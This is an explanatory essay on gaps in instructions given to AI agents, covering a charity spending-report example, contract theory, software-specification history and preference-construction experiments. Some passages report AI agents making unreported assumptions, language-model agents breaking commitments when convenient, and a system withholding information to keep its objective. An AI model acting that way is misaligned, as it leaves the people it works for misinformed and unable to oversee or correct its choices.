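# Ambiguity that appears only while an AI system is carrying out a delegated task

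## Three kinds of gap in a delegated task

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a company's shared files, to complete a task over many steps. A person who delegates a task to an agent describes the result they want and lets the agent decide how to produce it. They may not check on the work until the agent delivers something. A *run* is the period of work between the agent receiving a request and handing back control. In a longer run, the agent makes more choices alone, and it is more likely that the person would have cared about one of them.

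The *specification* is everything the person has told the agent, in any form, about what the result must be. It can include a one-line request, a forty-page requirements document, an attached sample, a standing instruction from last year or an answer the person gives halfway through. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions, divides a full specification into a goal (the final state and the deliverables), context (which sources and entities the task concerns, and how to submit the result) and constraints (what the agent may touch and what it must leave alone).

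No specification of a task worth delegating covers all of that. A *gap* is a point on which the specification allows several results that the person would not value equally. If someone asks for a chart and does not care whether the bars are blue or green, the specification leaves the colour open, but this is not a gap. Presumably most open points are like this, since delegation would otherwise be impractical.

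### Why the gaps are there

Economists and lawyers studied this problem long before computer scientists did. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance, and contract scholars have accepted for decades that people can hardly ever write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. One of its examples is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party meant it to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

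Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons for such gaps. Drafters cannot think of every circumstance, thinking and drafting take effort, and some conditions are hard to describe unambiguously. Drafters may also choose to leave out a term they could write now, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. This last reason differs from the others because more diligence at the start would not help; the parties would only write a worse term sooner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had mainly reward functions in mind, the numerical scores a system learns from during training. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same case for language models, arguing that nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone rate them.

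*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what people leave out of their requests. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to a report-writing agent, and when an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information that the original lacked. Of those 176 original questions, 45% lacked scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria or format. All of these questions had already produced disappointing answers, so the figures do not measure how often requests in general are incomplete.

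They also leave out why a question was rewritten, which matters here. A researcher who adds "since 2015" on the third attempt may have meant it all along, or may have learned from the first answer that the older literature was useless. The rewritten question would look the same in either case.

### A charity's spending report

Suppose the director of a small charity gives an agent access to the accounts folder and asks it to write a report for donors on the last five years of spending.

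The director's request does not specify whether "years" means fiscal or calendar years. She already knew she wanted fiscal years, so that donors could compare the report with the audited accounts, but she did not think to mention it. This is an *unstated requirement*, a gap the person could have closed at the outset if asked.

Partway through the run, the agent opens two ledgers, one from the finance office and one from an old grants database. They agree for four of the five years and differ by £40,000 for the other. The agent could follow either ledger, report both figures, or stop until somebody reconciles them, and the donors will read a different report in each case. Neither the director nor the agent knew at the start that the ledgers disagreed. This is an *unforeseen choice*, a gap nobody could have asked about at the outset because the facts or design decisions that raise it were unknown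 or did not yet exist.

An *unformed preference* is a gap that the agent could have asked about at the outset, but on which the person had no settled answer until seeing options or drafts. The tone of the director's report is an example, because the report could be frank or reassuring about a bad year. If the agent asked about this at the start, the director might well reply "frank". Then she reads a frank draft, imagines the largest donor reading it, and finds that she wants something else.

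*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar, invented example. A user wants a personal essay in "a unique tone" but cannot say which. One draft is too emotional, and a toned-down revision is too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that the essay should be restrained but still revealing. Kim and colleagues argue that asking "what kind of tone do you want?" fails here because the user has not yet formed a preference. Psychologists use the term "preference construction" for the general finding that people often form a preference while choosing, instead of reporting one they already had.

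Two questions separate the kinds:

1. Could anyone have put the question at the outset? If not, the gap is an unforeseen choice.
2. If so, could the person have answered it in a way they would still endorse at the end? If yes, it is an unstated requirement. If no, it is an unformed preference.

The words "still endorse" are the most important part of the test because people usually give an answer when asked a question, whether or not they will stand by it later. The director gave one, but an answer that she withdraws on seeing the draft has not closed the gap, even if it seemed to for an hour or two. This means nobody can apply the test with certainty until the work is over. At the start of a run, an agent can only estimate which kind of gap it faces.

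Other ways of sorting gaps serve other purposes. Huang and colleagues sort them by content, and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. Under their scheme, the fiscal-year question and the ledger question could both be gaps in context, even though the director could answer the first immediately and did not know the second existed. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, is closer to the scheme here. It calls an intent "underexpressed" if the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, and "indeterminate" if the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others. These categories match the unstated requirement and the unformed preference fairly well. The remaining category, "underconstrained", covers details on which any reasonable choice would do, which are not gaps under the definition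 above. The review has no separate category for the ledger problem, because its categories describe the state of the user's intent and the ledger problem starts with a fact about the accounts.

### Different remedies

Each kind of gap calls for a different response from the agent. It should ask about fiscal years early, before it builds every table on the wrong calendar. It cannot know at the start that the ledgers disagree, so it should ask when it finds the disagreement. For the tone, it should show the director something to react to, perhaps two versions of the opening paragraph.

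A mismatched remedy wastes effort or does harm. Writing two complete reports, one by fiscal year and one by calendar year, is unnecessary when one question could have settled which was needed. Asking about tone is in a way worse, because the user may give a confident answer that is wrong, and the agent will have every reason to rely on it. Ram and colleagues note that in interfaces, the same follow-up question may help one user state a preference and another discover one. Most of the systems they reviewed still use a single technique, whatever the user's state.

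All three kinds of gap appeared in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a small study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm gave everyday errands to a web-browsing agent. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions. One, looking for restaurants, would have liked it to ask about budget and whether the user was vegan, both of which are unstated requirements. Another errand was to work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ticket prices turned out to vary by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the maximum price or weekend prices only. Several people also changed their requirements after seeing results, adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu or changing a format they had requested.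 A study of twelve people at one firm cannot show how common these gaps are, but it does show that they can arise within an hour of ordinary errands.

### Mixed cases

The gap in the ledger example can be partly an unforeseen choice and partly a policy that the director could have stated and didn't. A careful director might have written "where sources conflict, follow the finance office" without knowing of any conflict, so a general rule can cover a choice that nobody specifically foresaw. One of the tasks in *AM-Bench* is similar: the full instructions for a sales report name the authoritative source, while the ambiguous version refers only to the available sources. Whether such a rule closes the gap depends on the second half of the test, which is whether the director would still endorse it once she knew the facts. She might not if she learned that the missing £40,000 was a real grant that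 the finance office had entered under the wrong year.

In another mixture, the person knows the answer all along, but the agent has no way to see that there is a question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), trained annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of a set of well-specified programming and database tasks. One request was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could recover each piece by asking a simulated colleague the right question. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which a reader can often spot from the request alone.

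By the test, these gaps are unstated requirements, because the colleague had a firm answer from the start. But asking every question before looking at the data would have missed most of them. It is better to look first and then ask, which takes little effort if looking takes a few minutes and more if the gap lies deep in the work. Because Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks to make gaps surface this way, the two percentages do not measure how often this happens with real requests.

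A gap about tone can also be of more than one kind. If nobody knew about the bad year until the agent added up the figures, the question of how frankly to present it was unforeseen and the director's preference was unformed.

### Silent choices, late requirements and plain errors

An agent makes an *unreported assumption* when it meets a gap, picks an answer and carries on without telling the person. In the charity's case, the agent would use the finance ledger throughout its report and never mention the other one. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller without a car who books accommodation from an agent's itinerary and only then discovers that the plan assumes driving. The paper compares 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated.

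These assumptions are hard to catch from outside. The aquarium agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents have their own prices. Two of the twelve participants noticed, one because the agent had raised the matter and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, their three agents mostly went ahead without any sign of having noticed. With all the targeted details removed, scores for how well the answers met the original question fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test set. Where they also checked citations, the share that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly, so checking a report's citations may not reveal that it answers the wrong question.

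If the person does notice, they often state a *late requirement*, meaning one first expressed after work has begun. Any of the three kinds of gap can lead to one. Records of real use contain late requirements, and they are very common in coding. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reconstructs programming tasks from recorded sessions, and 87.6% of those tasks draw on something the user wrote after the opening message. But a late requirement does not by itself show that the gap was impossible to close sooner. For example, if a user replies to a draft with "please use fiscal years", one early question would have prevented that late requirement.

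A plain error is different from a gap. If the director asked for five years and the report covers four, the agent failed to do something she had already stated. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to a coding agent's work. It attributed 36.49% to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and 15.36% to an underspecified instruction, as when a developer wanted separate pages of results and the agent read "pagination" as endless scrolling.

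The comparison is rough because the cause was unclear in more than a quarter of the episodes, and the labels from the model that assigned causes matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. It probably also undercounts gaps, because developers don't object to assumptions they don't notice. Even so, a large part of what annoys people about coding agents seems unrelated to gaps, and better questions would not fix it.

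### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that a person and an agent cannot close some gaps before the work begins, however carefully the person writes and however well the agent asks. One example is enough to establish this, such as a pair of ledgers with a disagreement that nobody knew about and that no sensible general rule would have resolved.

The strong claim is that most of the important gaps cannot be closed in advance. A gap is important if settling it wrongly would lead the person to reject the result or have much of it redone. If only the weak claim holds, a good round of opening questions is mostly enough, and the agent needs to interrupt only now and then. If the strong claim holds, an agent that asks excellent questions at the start and nothing afterward will regularly deliver something the person does not want.

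The evidence so far is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that many of an agent's assumptions arise at decision points that nobody can predict while planning, which favours the strong claim. Wen and colleagues found that missing scope and obscured terminology hurt the answers more than missing preferences did, which seems to count against the claim because a person can often supply scope and terms when asked. But they scored every answer against the original, complete question, using criteria fixed in advance, so their test could not include unformed preferences.

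## Choices that the work itself creates

The two ledgers in the charity's accounts disagreed before the agent opened them, so a patient director could have found the conflict herself, though only by doing part of the agent's job. Other questions are harder to anticipate because they arise only after someone has made an earlier choice. For example, if the agent shows the five years in a chart, it must decide whether to let one exceptional year set the scale and flatten the rest, a question it would not face with a table.

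### Swartout and Balzer's two arguments

Around 1980, some computer scientists recommended finishing a program's specification before starting to implement it. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, gave two arguments that this is impossible.

First, the available means have limits that can force a change to the specification. Suppose a program needs a stack, a list where items are added and removed at one end only, and the specification sets no maximum size. If the programmer stores the stack in an array, a block of memory of fixed length, the stack now has a maximum size, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

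The second argument is that choosing how to do a task can suggest additions to it. A programmer writing the search command for a text editor may find an existing routine that handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any character. The client did not ask for wild cards but may want them, and including them would now take almost no extra work.

Swartout and Balzer illustrated both arguments with the controller for a mechanical package router, a machine that sorts packages into bins. The problem develops in steps:

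1. The requirement is that every package ends up in the bin for its destination. There are no pipes or switches yet, and the requirement looks complete.
2. The designers choose a mechanism. Packages slide by gravity from a single station through branching pipes. At each fork a switch sends a package one way or the other, and the controller sets the switches to suit each package's destination.
3. The mechanism has limits. Packages slide at unpredictable speeds, so one can catch up with another, and a switch cannot safely move while a package is inside it. If two packages arrive close together and need to go different ways, the second follows the first into the wrong pipe.
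4. Holding packages back at the station makes this rarer but cannot rule it out. With this machine, the original requirement is impossible. The client must accept some misrouted packages or pay for a different machine.
5. Accepting them raises questions that made no sense at step 1. Does it matter which wrong bin a package reaches? May the controller misroute a second package in order to rescue the first?

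The second argument applies to the router as well. The controller needs sensors to tell when a switch is clear. With sensors at the bins too, it could report each misrouted package and the bin it was meant for. A client who expected no errors would have had no reason to ask for such a report, but may well want one after learning that the router makes them.

*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) uses a formula from the software researchers Zave and Jackson that expresses the first argument compactly:

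K, S ⊢ R

K stands for assumptions about the surroundings, S for a description of what the machine does, and R for the client's requirements. The formula means that K and S together guarantee R. Zave and Jackson call S the specification, but what a person tells an agent is closer to R. For the router, K includes the unpredictable speeds, so no S can guarantee that every package arrives. The engineer and the client have to find a different R. They learn that they need one only by searching for an S, which is a large part of the work.

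An experienced engineer would often have seen the problem coming. After the first router, everybody in the trade knows that packages bunch up, and an engineer can ask about misrouting on the first day. Whether a choice is unforeseen therefore depends on what the person or AI doing the work already knows, and an AI agent with broad knowledge should foresee more than most people. It can ask about the maximum size of a stack before writing any code. But it can't know from general knowledge that this particular charity's ledgers disagree.

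Swartout and Balzer's examples also show only that the work can change the specification, not how often it does. Feather's *Specification and Transformation* (1984) adds some weight because it came from a research group that had good reason to prefer a fixed specification. Feather worked with Swartout and Balzer at the University of Southern California, where the group wanted people to write a formal specification first and then turn it into a program with a computer's help. Yet Feather lists discoveries made while attempting the implementation among the reasons why that second step cannot be automatic.

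Later studies of designers and programmers reached similar conclusions. *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) describes research in which a client's requirements changed radically during a project. The researchers thought different requirements had become "accessible or salient" as the work went on, not that the client had corrected mistaken ideas. *A Qualitative Study on the Implementation Design Decisions of Developers* (2023) found that developers keep interpreting and defining requirements throughout implementation. Microsoft's current guidance, *Spec Amendment During Implementation*, describes a specification written beforehand as a hypothesis and sets out a procedure for amending it partway through.

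However, many obstacles change only the method. Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026) report in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* on an exam-grading application that one of them built with an AI coding assistant. Its document preview failed because web browsers block the type of address it used. The developer still wanted the preview she had asked for, so there was no gap in her instructions. An agent that meets such an obstacle should find another way to do what was asked.

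### Brooks on deciding what to build

Unlike Swartout and Balzer, who start from the means, the software engineer Frederick Brooks starts from the client. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he divides the difficulty of software into two parts. The essential part is working out the concepts: what data there is, how it relates, and what the program must do. The accidental part is expressing those concepts in a programming language. If the accidental part takes half of all effort, removing it only doubles productivity. For a tenfold gain, the accidental part would have to take at least nine tenths of the effort, and Brooks thought it took much less.

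Within the essential part, Brooks considered deciding precisely what to build the hardest single task, and the most difficult to put right later. The client, he wrote, "does not know what he wants". He gave several reasons, and they do not all describe the same kind of gap:

- The client has almost never thought about the problem in enough detail. A patient interviewer could often fix this, so many of these gaps are unstated requirements.
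- The client usually does not know which questions need answers. An experienced engineer may know some of them. The rest are unforeseen choices.
- Software acts and moves, and people find its behaviour hard to imagine. A client may therefore have no settled view until there is something to try, which makes the gap an unformed preference.

Brooks goes further and asserts that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern software product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. His remedy is the prototype, a rough working version for the client to test. He offers no measurements and relies on his judgement from managing large projects. He also does not distinguish gaps in a specification that better questions would close from those that would remain.

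AI has since provided a rough test of Brooks's argument. He expected little from it because he thought it would help people express what they wanted but not help them decide. He greatly underestimated how much faster AI could make programming. Weber and colleagues' developer wrote no code by hand, had a first version in three working days, and used it to grade an exam with 27 students and 324 answers. But if Brooks was right about the essential part, deciding what to build should still have been difficult.

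On the third day of the project, the assistant built a report to show to students who came to discuss their grades. The specification asked for a checkbox for each grading criterion. The report matched the specification exactly and passed its tests, but it was wrong because the students needed feedback they could read. Fixing it took two revisions of a few minutes each. The developer was also the user and the subject expert, so the mistake didn't come from misunderstanding a client. This is only one project, described by the people who ran it, and asking at the start what students would do with the report might have caught the problem. Still, it suggests that quick coding and perfect communication are not enough to remove gaps between what is specified and what is needed.

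Weber and colleagues distinguish "knowable" requirements from "discoverable" ones. Privacy rules and the structure of the data were knowable, and the developer fixed them in advance. Weber and colleagues describe the two kinds of requirement as ends of a spectrum, because even the compliance part of the system had screens whose design emerged only in use.

### Why contracts stay incomplete

Economists reach a similar conclusion through the idea of a complete contract, or *complete contingent contract*. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it, this is an enforceable contract that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, where a state of the world is one full way the relevant facts could turn out. Such a contract would align the agent's interests with those of the principal, the person who delegates, whatever happened.

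Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair reasons why nobody writes such contracts with reasons why designers give AI systems imperfect objectives. The first two columns below follow their pairing, and the third covers whether more effort at the start would help.

| Why the contract is incomplete | Counterpart in an AI system's objective | Would more effort at the start help? |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters cannot think of every circumstance | Side effects that the designer did not think of | Sometimes |
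| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly | Yes, at a price |
| Nobody can describe or verify a condition well enough to enforce it | No known technique can make a system learn the intended objective | Not without better techniques |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the objective | No, because the information comes later |
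| The parties expect a court or other third party to fill the gap | A third party fills the gap later | No, for the same reason |
| Someone gains by leaving a term out | The designer hides information from a system to improve its learning, or a system withholds information to keep its current objective | No, because the omission is deliberate |

The row on planned renegotiation matters most for unforeseen choices. Waiting to decide can save time, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the charity's director could write a rule now for any conflict between ledgers, with a one-in-four chance that it will be wrong for the conflict that turns up. If a wrong rule leads to two days of rework, writing the rule now leads to half a day of rework on average. Answering a question when the conflict appears might take her ten minutes, provided it reaches her before much of the report depends on the answer.

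Waiting makes the most sense when the facts are likely to change. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the economics of incomplete contracts to agents that operate people's online accounts. An agreement about what such an agent may do will soon be out of date, however carefully it is drafted, because platforms redesign their interfaces, agents become more capable, new security holes appear and regulators change their expectations.

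When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody still has to decide what to do. Economists call the authority to do so a *residual control right*, and much of their work on incomplete contracts concerns who should hold it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which discusses AI systems that support decisions, draws on an older distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. The director has formal authority over which ledger to use. But if only the agent knows that there are two ledgers, and it picks one without telling the director, the agent has real authority over that choice.

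### Where the analogy with contracts fails

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human agents have interests of their own, whereas an AI agent has, in principle, only the goal that its designer gave it. The principal has to pay human agents to put the principal's interests first, which makes renegotiation expensive. A builder halfway through a house can demand a high price for a change, and the original contract sets the terms on which the two sides bargain. A director who changes her mind does not have to buy an AI agent's consent, so leaving a point open should cost her less than it would the builder's client.

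This holds only as far as the agent's actual objective matches the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that any divergence puts the system and the human in a kind of strategic contest, even if the system is simple. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language-model agents negotiate contracts and then carry them out, and found that they broke their commitments when convenient. Those agents were dealing with a counterparty, so the result does not show that an agent would treat its own user the same way. The agents also left out contingencies they could easily have expressed in plain language, so some of the incompleteness was avoidable.

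The analogy is also weak because human contracts rely on much that nobody writes down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not depend on vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it. Custom, law, reputation and conscience all supply an implied term against breaking things, and the employer can rely on that term without foreseeing the vase.

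Today's language models are closer to the worker than to the robot. They have learned many ordinary norms from text, and an agent with access to the charity's accounts presumably does not need to be told to leave the originals intact. Common sense settles most open points before they become a problem, but not those on which a sensible stranger could reasonably choose either option, such as which ledger to rely on.

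Finally, a reward function has to work in every situation a system will meet, but the director's request has to cover only one report, and she may be available while the agent writes it. Her problem is much smaller than the one Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered, so the impossibility of a perfect reward function doesn't show that a good request is impossible.

### Ten answers or 1,023

Even if people could foresee every question, there might be too many to answer. Suppose that a task contains ten successive two-way choices, and that each question depends on how the earlier ones came out. There is one possible first question. There are two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and so on up to 512 possible tenth questions. The total is:

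1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

A person who settles everything in advance, without knowing which way the work will go, must answer all 1,023 questions. If the agent asks each question as it arises, the person answers only ten, because the other 1,013 never come up. With twenty choices, the numbers are 1,048,575 and 20.

The result relies heavily on the assumption that each question depends on everything before it. If the ten questions are independent, ten answers in advance are enough. If each depends only on the outcome immediately before it, every question after the first has two versions, and 19 answers are enough.

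The number of questions also depends on what determines which one comes next. Sometimes the person's earlier answers do. Once the director has said that she wants a written report, nobody needs to ask about slide design. If an agent can work out each question without doing any of the task, it can interview her at the start, follow her answers along a single path, and stop after ten questions. The large number applies when the path depends on facts that only the work reveals, such as whether the ledgers agree or whether a grant has no receipts.

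Most tasks presumably contain some of each. The example has nine steps from one question to the next. If unknown facts decide three of those steps and the director's own answers decide the other six, a complete set of advance answers has between 21 entries (if the three come last) and 63 (if they come first). Writing them would be tedious, but there are far fewer than 1,023. The counting argument therefore supports the strong claim, that most of the important gaps cannot be closed in advance, only for tasks in which discoveries keep changing what the next question is.

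### When one principle answers many questions

A more general reply to the counting argument is that a single principle can settle hundreds of the 1,023 questions, so nobody has to answer them one at a time. For example, "Where sources conflict, follow the finance office" applies to every conflict between sources, in any year and on any branch.

One principle in Weber and colleagues' project worked this way. On the first day, the developer wrote down that the application must never accept a score suggested by AI without an explicit action from the teacher. Under this rule, when a teacher leaves a question untouched, the application records no score and the question stays pending. The developer turned the rule into automated tests. When she later let the application accept PDF files and computational notebooks, the rule covered those too, because it did not depend on the kind of work students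 handed in.

The rule had limits, as a later version of the application shows. That version gives students written feedback instead of grades. A rule about scores does not settle whether a human should read the feedback first, so somebody has to decide that separately. (Teaching assistants do read it, and they add comments of their own.)

A principle succeeds only if it gives a definite answer in a case nobody foresaw and the person endorses that answer once they know the facts. Vague principles tend not to give a definite answer. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract that stipulates "no harmful bias". The clause applies almost everywhere, but what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context. An extreme case is "do what I would want", which applies to all 1,023 questions without settling any of them.

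Precise principles tend to give the wrong answer in some situations. To stop a robot from breaking a vase while it carries boxes, a designer might tell it to minimise its impact on its surroundings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list cases in which this instruction gives the wrong answer or no clear one. In one, the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. An exception for emergencies would fix the first case but give the wrong answer in the second.

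A principle can also be right on nearly every question and still fairly often lead to an error somewhere in a long task. If it gives the right answer 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten questions in a task right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99%, the chance is about 90%. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the errors are. A misjudged chart scale is a nuisance, but using the wrong ledger could give donors a false figure.

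The developer's rule about scores worked well partly because it specified who decides, rather than what any score should be. Rules of this type can remain useful after surprises that would make a rule about the answer itself wrong. The director could tell the agent never to choose between conflicting figures without asking her. She would probably still endorse that instruction after learning about the misdated grant, whereas "follow the finance office" would have given her donors the wrong total. But her instruction does not reduce the number of questions she has to answer during the work, because the agent still has to ask her about each conflict when it finds one.

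## How preferences form when people are asked to choose

Someone who tells the agent to ask the director about every conflict assumes that she will have an answer when it asks. With the two ledgers she probably will, because she can find out which figure is correct. But she can't look up whether the report should be frank or reassuring, and she may have to work that out on the spot. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied what people do in this position, mostly by asking them about gambles.

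They were testing economists' assumption of *procedure invariance*. As Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a person's preference between two options should not depend on how it is measured. Weight has this property. A pan balance compares two objects directly and a sliding scale measures them one at a time, but both put the objects in the same order. If preferences are like weights, people should rank two options the same way whether they choose between them or say what each is worth.

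### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like these:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The P bet offers a high probability of winning and the $ bet offers a large prize.

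In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Under procedure invariance, the bet a student picks should also get the higher price. The students picked the P bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually put a higher price on the $ bet. For 127 students, this *preference reversal* occurred in every pair in which they had picked the P bet.

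Two further experiments changed the conditions. In one, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet. In the other, 14 students played for real money. They made every choice and named every price three times, and only the third answer was binding.

| Experiment | After picking the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | After picking the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
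| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money, selling prices | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone would produce mistakes in both directions at similar rates, but the two columns differ too much for that. Indifference does not explain the result either, because in the first experiment, students who reversed had rated their original preference as strongly as students who were consistent.

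Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people using different methods for the two tasks. To price an attractive bet, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the chance of losing, usually by too little. They therefore price the $ bet high, because they start from $16. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and give the probabilities more weight. One participant said the value of the $ bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

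These inconsistencies can cost money. One student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment chose the P bet over the $ bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the $ bet and 400 for the P bet. If he acted on those answers, the experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550, swap it for the P bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and have no bet, and the same trades could be repeated. When the experimenters interviewed eleven of the students who had reversed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". The other two insisted that both of their answers were right.

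*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that gamblers also reversed their preferences when Lichtenstein and Slovic took the experiment to Las Vegas. For one pair of bets at the Four Queens Casino, 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. In 1979 two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to remove them. To their surprise, many participants still reversed their preferences.

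The problem also appears outside gambling. Slovic describes a study of two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked that programme. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have picked it. When people choose, they seem to look for a reason they can defend, and saving more lives is a good one. Filling in the number forces them to decide how much money a life is worth, which few people have worked out.

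### Three umpires

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He borrows an illustration from the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, who compare three views of values to three baseball umpires:

1. "I call them as I see them." People have values in the way they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some error.
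2. "I call them as they are." People know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table.
3. "They ain't nothing till I call them." People commonly construct their values when somebody asks.

Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best, though he doesn't claim this for every preference. He means preferences about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

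The difference between the first and third umpires matters when an agent has a question. If the director already has a preference about tone before the agent asks, better questions will measure it more accurately. If she constructs the preference while answering, any wording of the question will help shape it.

Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, separates two things that critics often treat as one: preferring one description of the same option over another, and lacking a complete and stable ranking of everything one might want. The first is a mistake, as when someone favours a treatment that cures 80% of patients over one that fails to cure 20%. Hill argues that the second is rational, so a charity director with no settled view on how to describe a bad year isn't necessarily confused or careless. She may never have needed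 one.

### Building a preference well

If there is often no value to uncover, whoever asks the question is helping to construct one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare this work to architecture, which can be done well or badly, rather than archaeology, which tries to uncover what is already there without disturbing it. They offer guidelines, which they call a "building code", to reduce the faults that can arise during construction.

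They add that the code has to suit the purpose, which may be design or prediction. Someone predicting what shoppers will buy presumably wants to reproduce the conditions in the shop, including the distractions and the hurry, while someone designing a product or a policy would rather know what people want after careful thought. An agent writing the charity's report needs to do some of both, helping the director reach a view she can defend and anticipating how she will react to the finished report.

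Slovic gives an example of preferences being constructed deliberately. Economists often ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up the air, and treat the answer as the value of the improvement. In one experiment, people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each, and 41% picked the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer. Slovic and two colleagues proposed replacing the single question with a structured interview based on *multi-attribute utility theory*. This method breaks a complicated option into its dimensions, helps people judge each one and say how much it matters, then combines the judgements.

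For the director, that would mean first discussing what donors need to know, what she fears they will conclude, and which of these matters more, and then discussing tone. This takes longer than asking "frank or reassuring?", and is hardly worth doing for minor choices such as the colour of a chart. It also gives the interviewer influence. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors who explain treatment options help to construct their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating them. An agent that decides which options to show has similar influence.

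### Hard choices and false confidence

People sometimes draw on past experience when they choose. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) compares a first-time parent looking for a baby stroller with a parent who has already owned one. The new parent doesn't know whether to want a heavy stroller, which may be more stable, or a light one, which may be easier to steer. The experienced parent has pushed a heavy stroller around and now considers only light ones. Hoeffler and Ariely ran three experiments to find out which parts of experience make this difference.

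For the first, they needed something nobody had a preference about, and settled on unpleasant noises. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that counted toward the listener's pay. They divided 84 students into four groups:

- One group read descriptions of the noises.
- Another read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- A third made easy choices, for example between 0.15 and 0.13 points for exactly the same noise, and heard the one they chose.
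- The fourth made hard choices, for example between 0.15 points for one noise and 0.40 for a louder one of the same length, and also heard the one they chose.

Each student then made 45 choices among new noises, said how sure they were of each choice, and then rated the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a noise over one they later rated higher.

They conclude that the hard choices produced more stable preferences than the easy ones. The evidence is fairly thin, since the two groups did not differ significantly in total violations. Violations fell over the 45 choices in every group except the hard-choice group, which may mean that those students had mostly settled their preferences beforehand.

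The result for confidence is clearer. Students who had started with easy choices were significantly surer of their later preferences than those who started with hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the easy choices led students to believe they knew what they liked, when they had not yet had to make any trade-offs.

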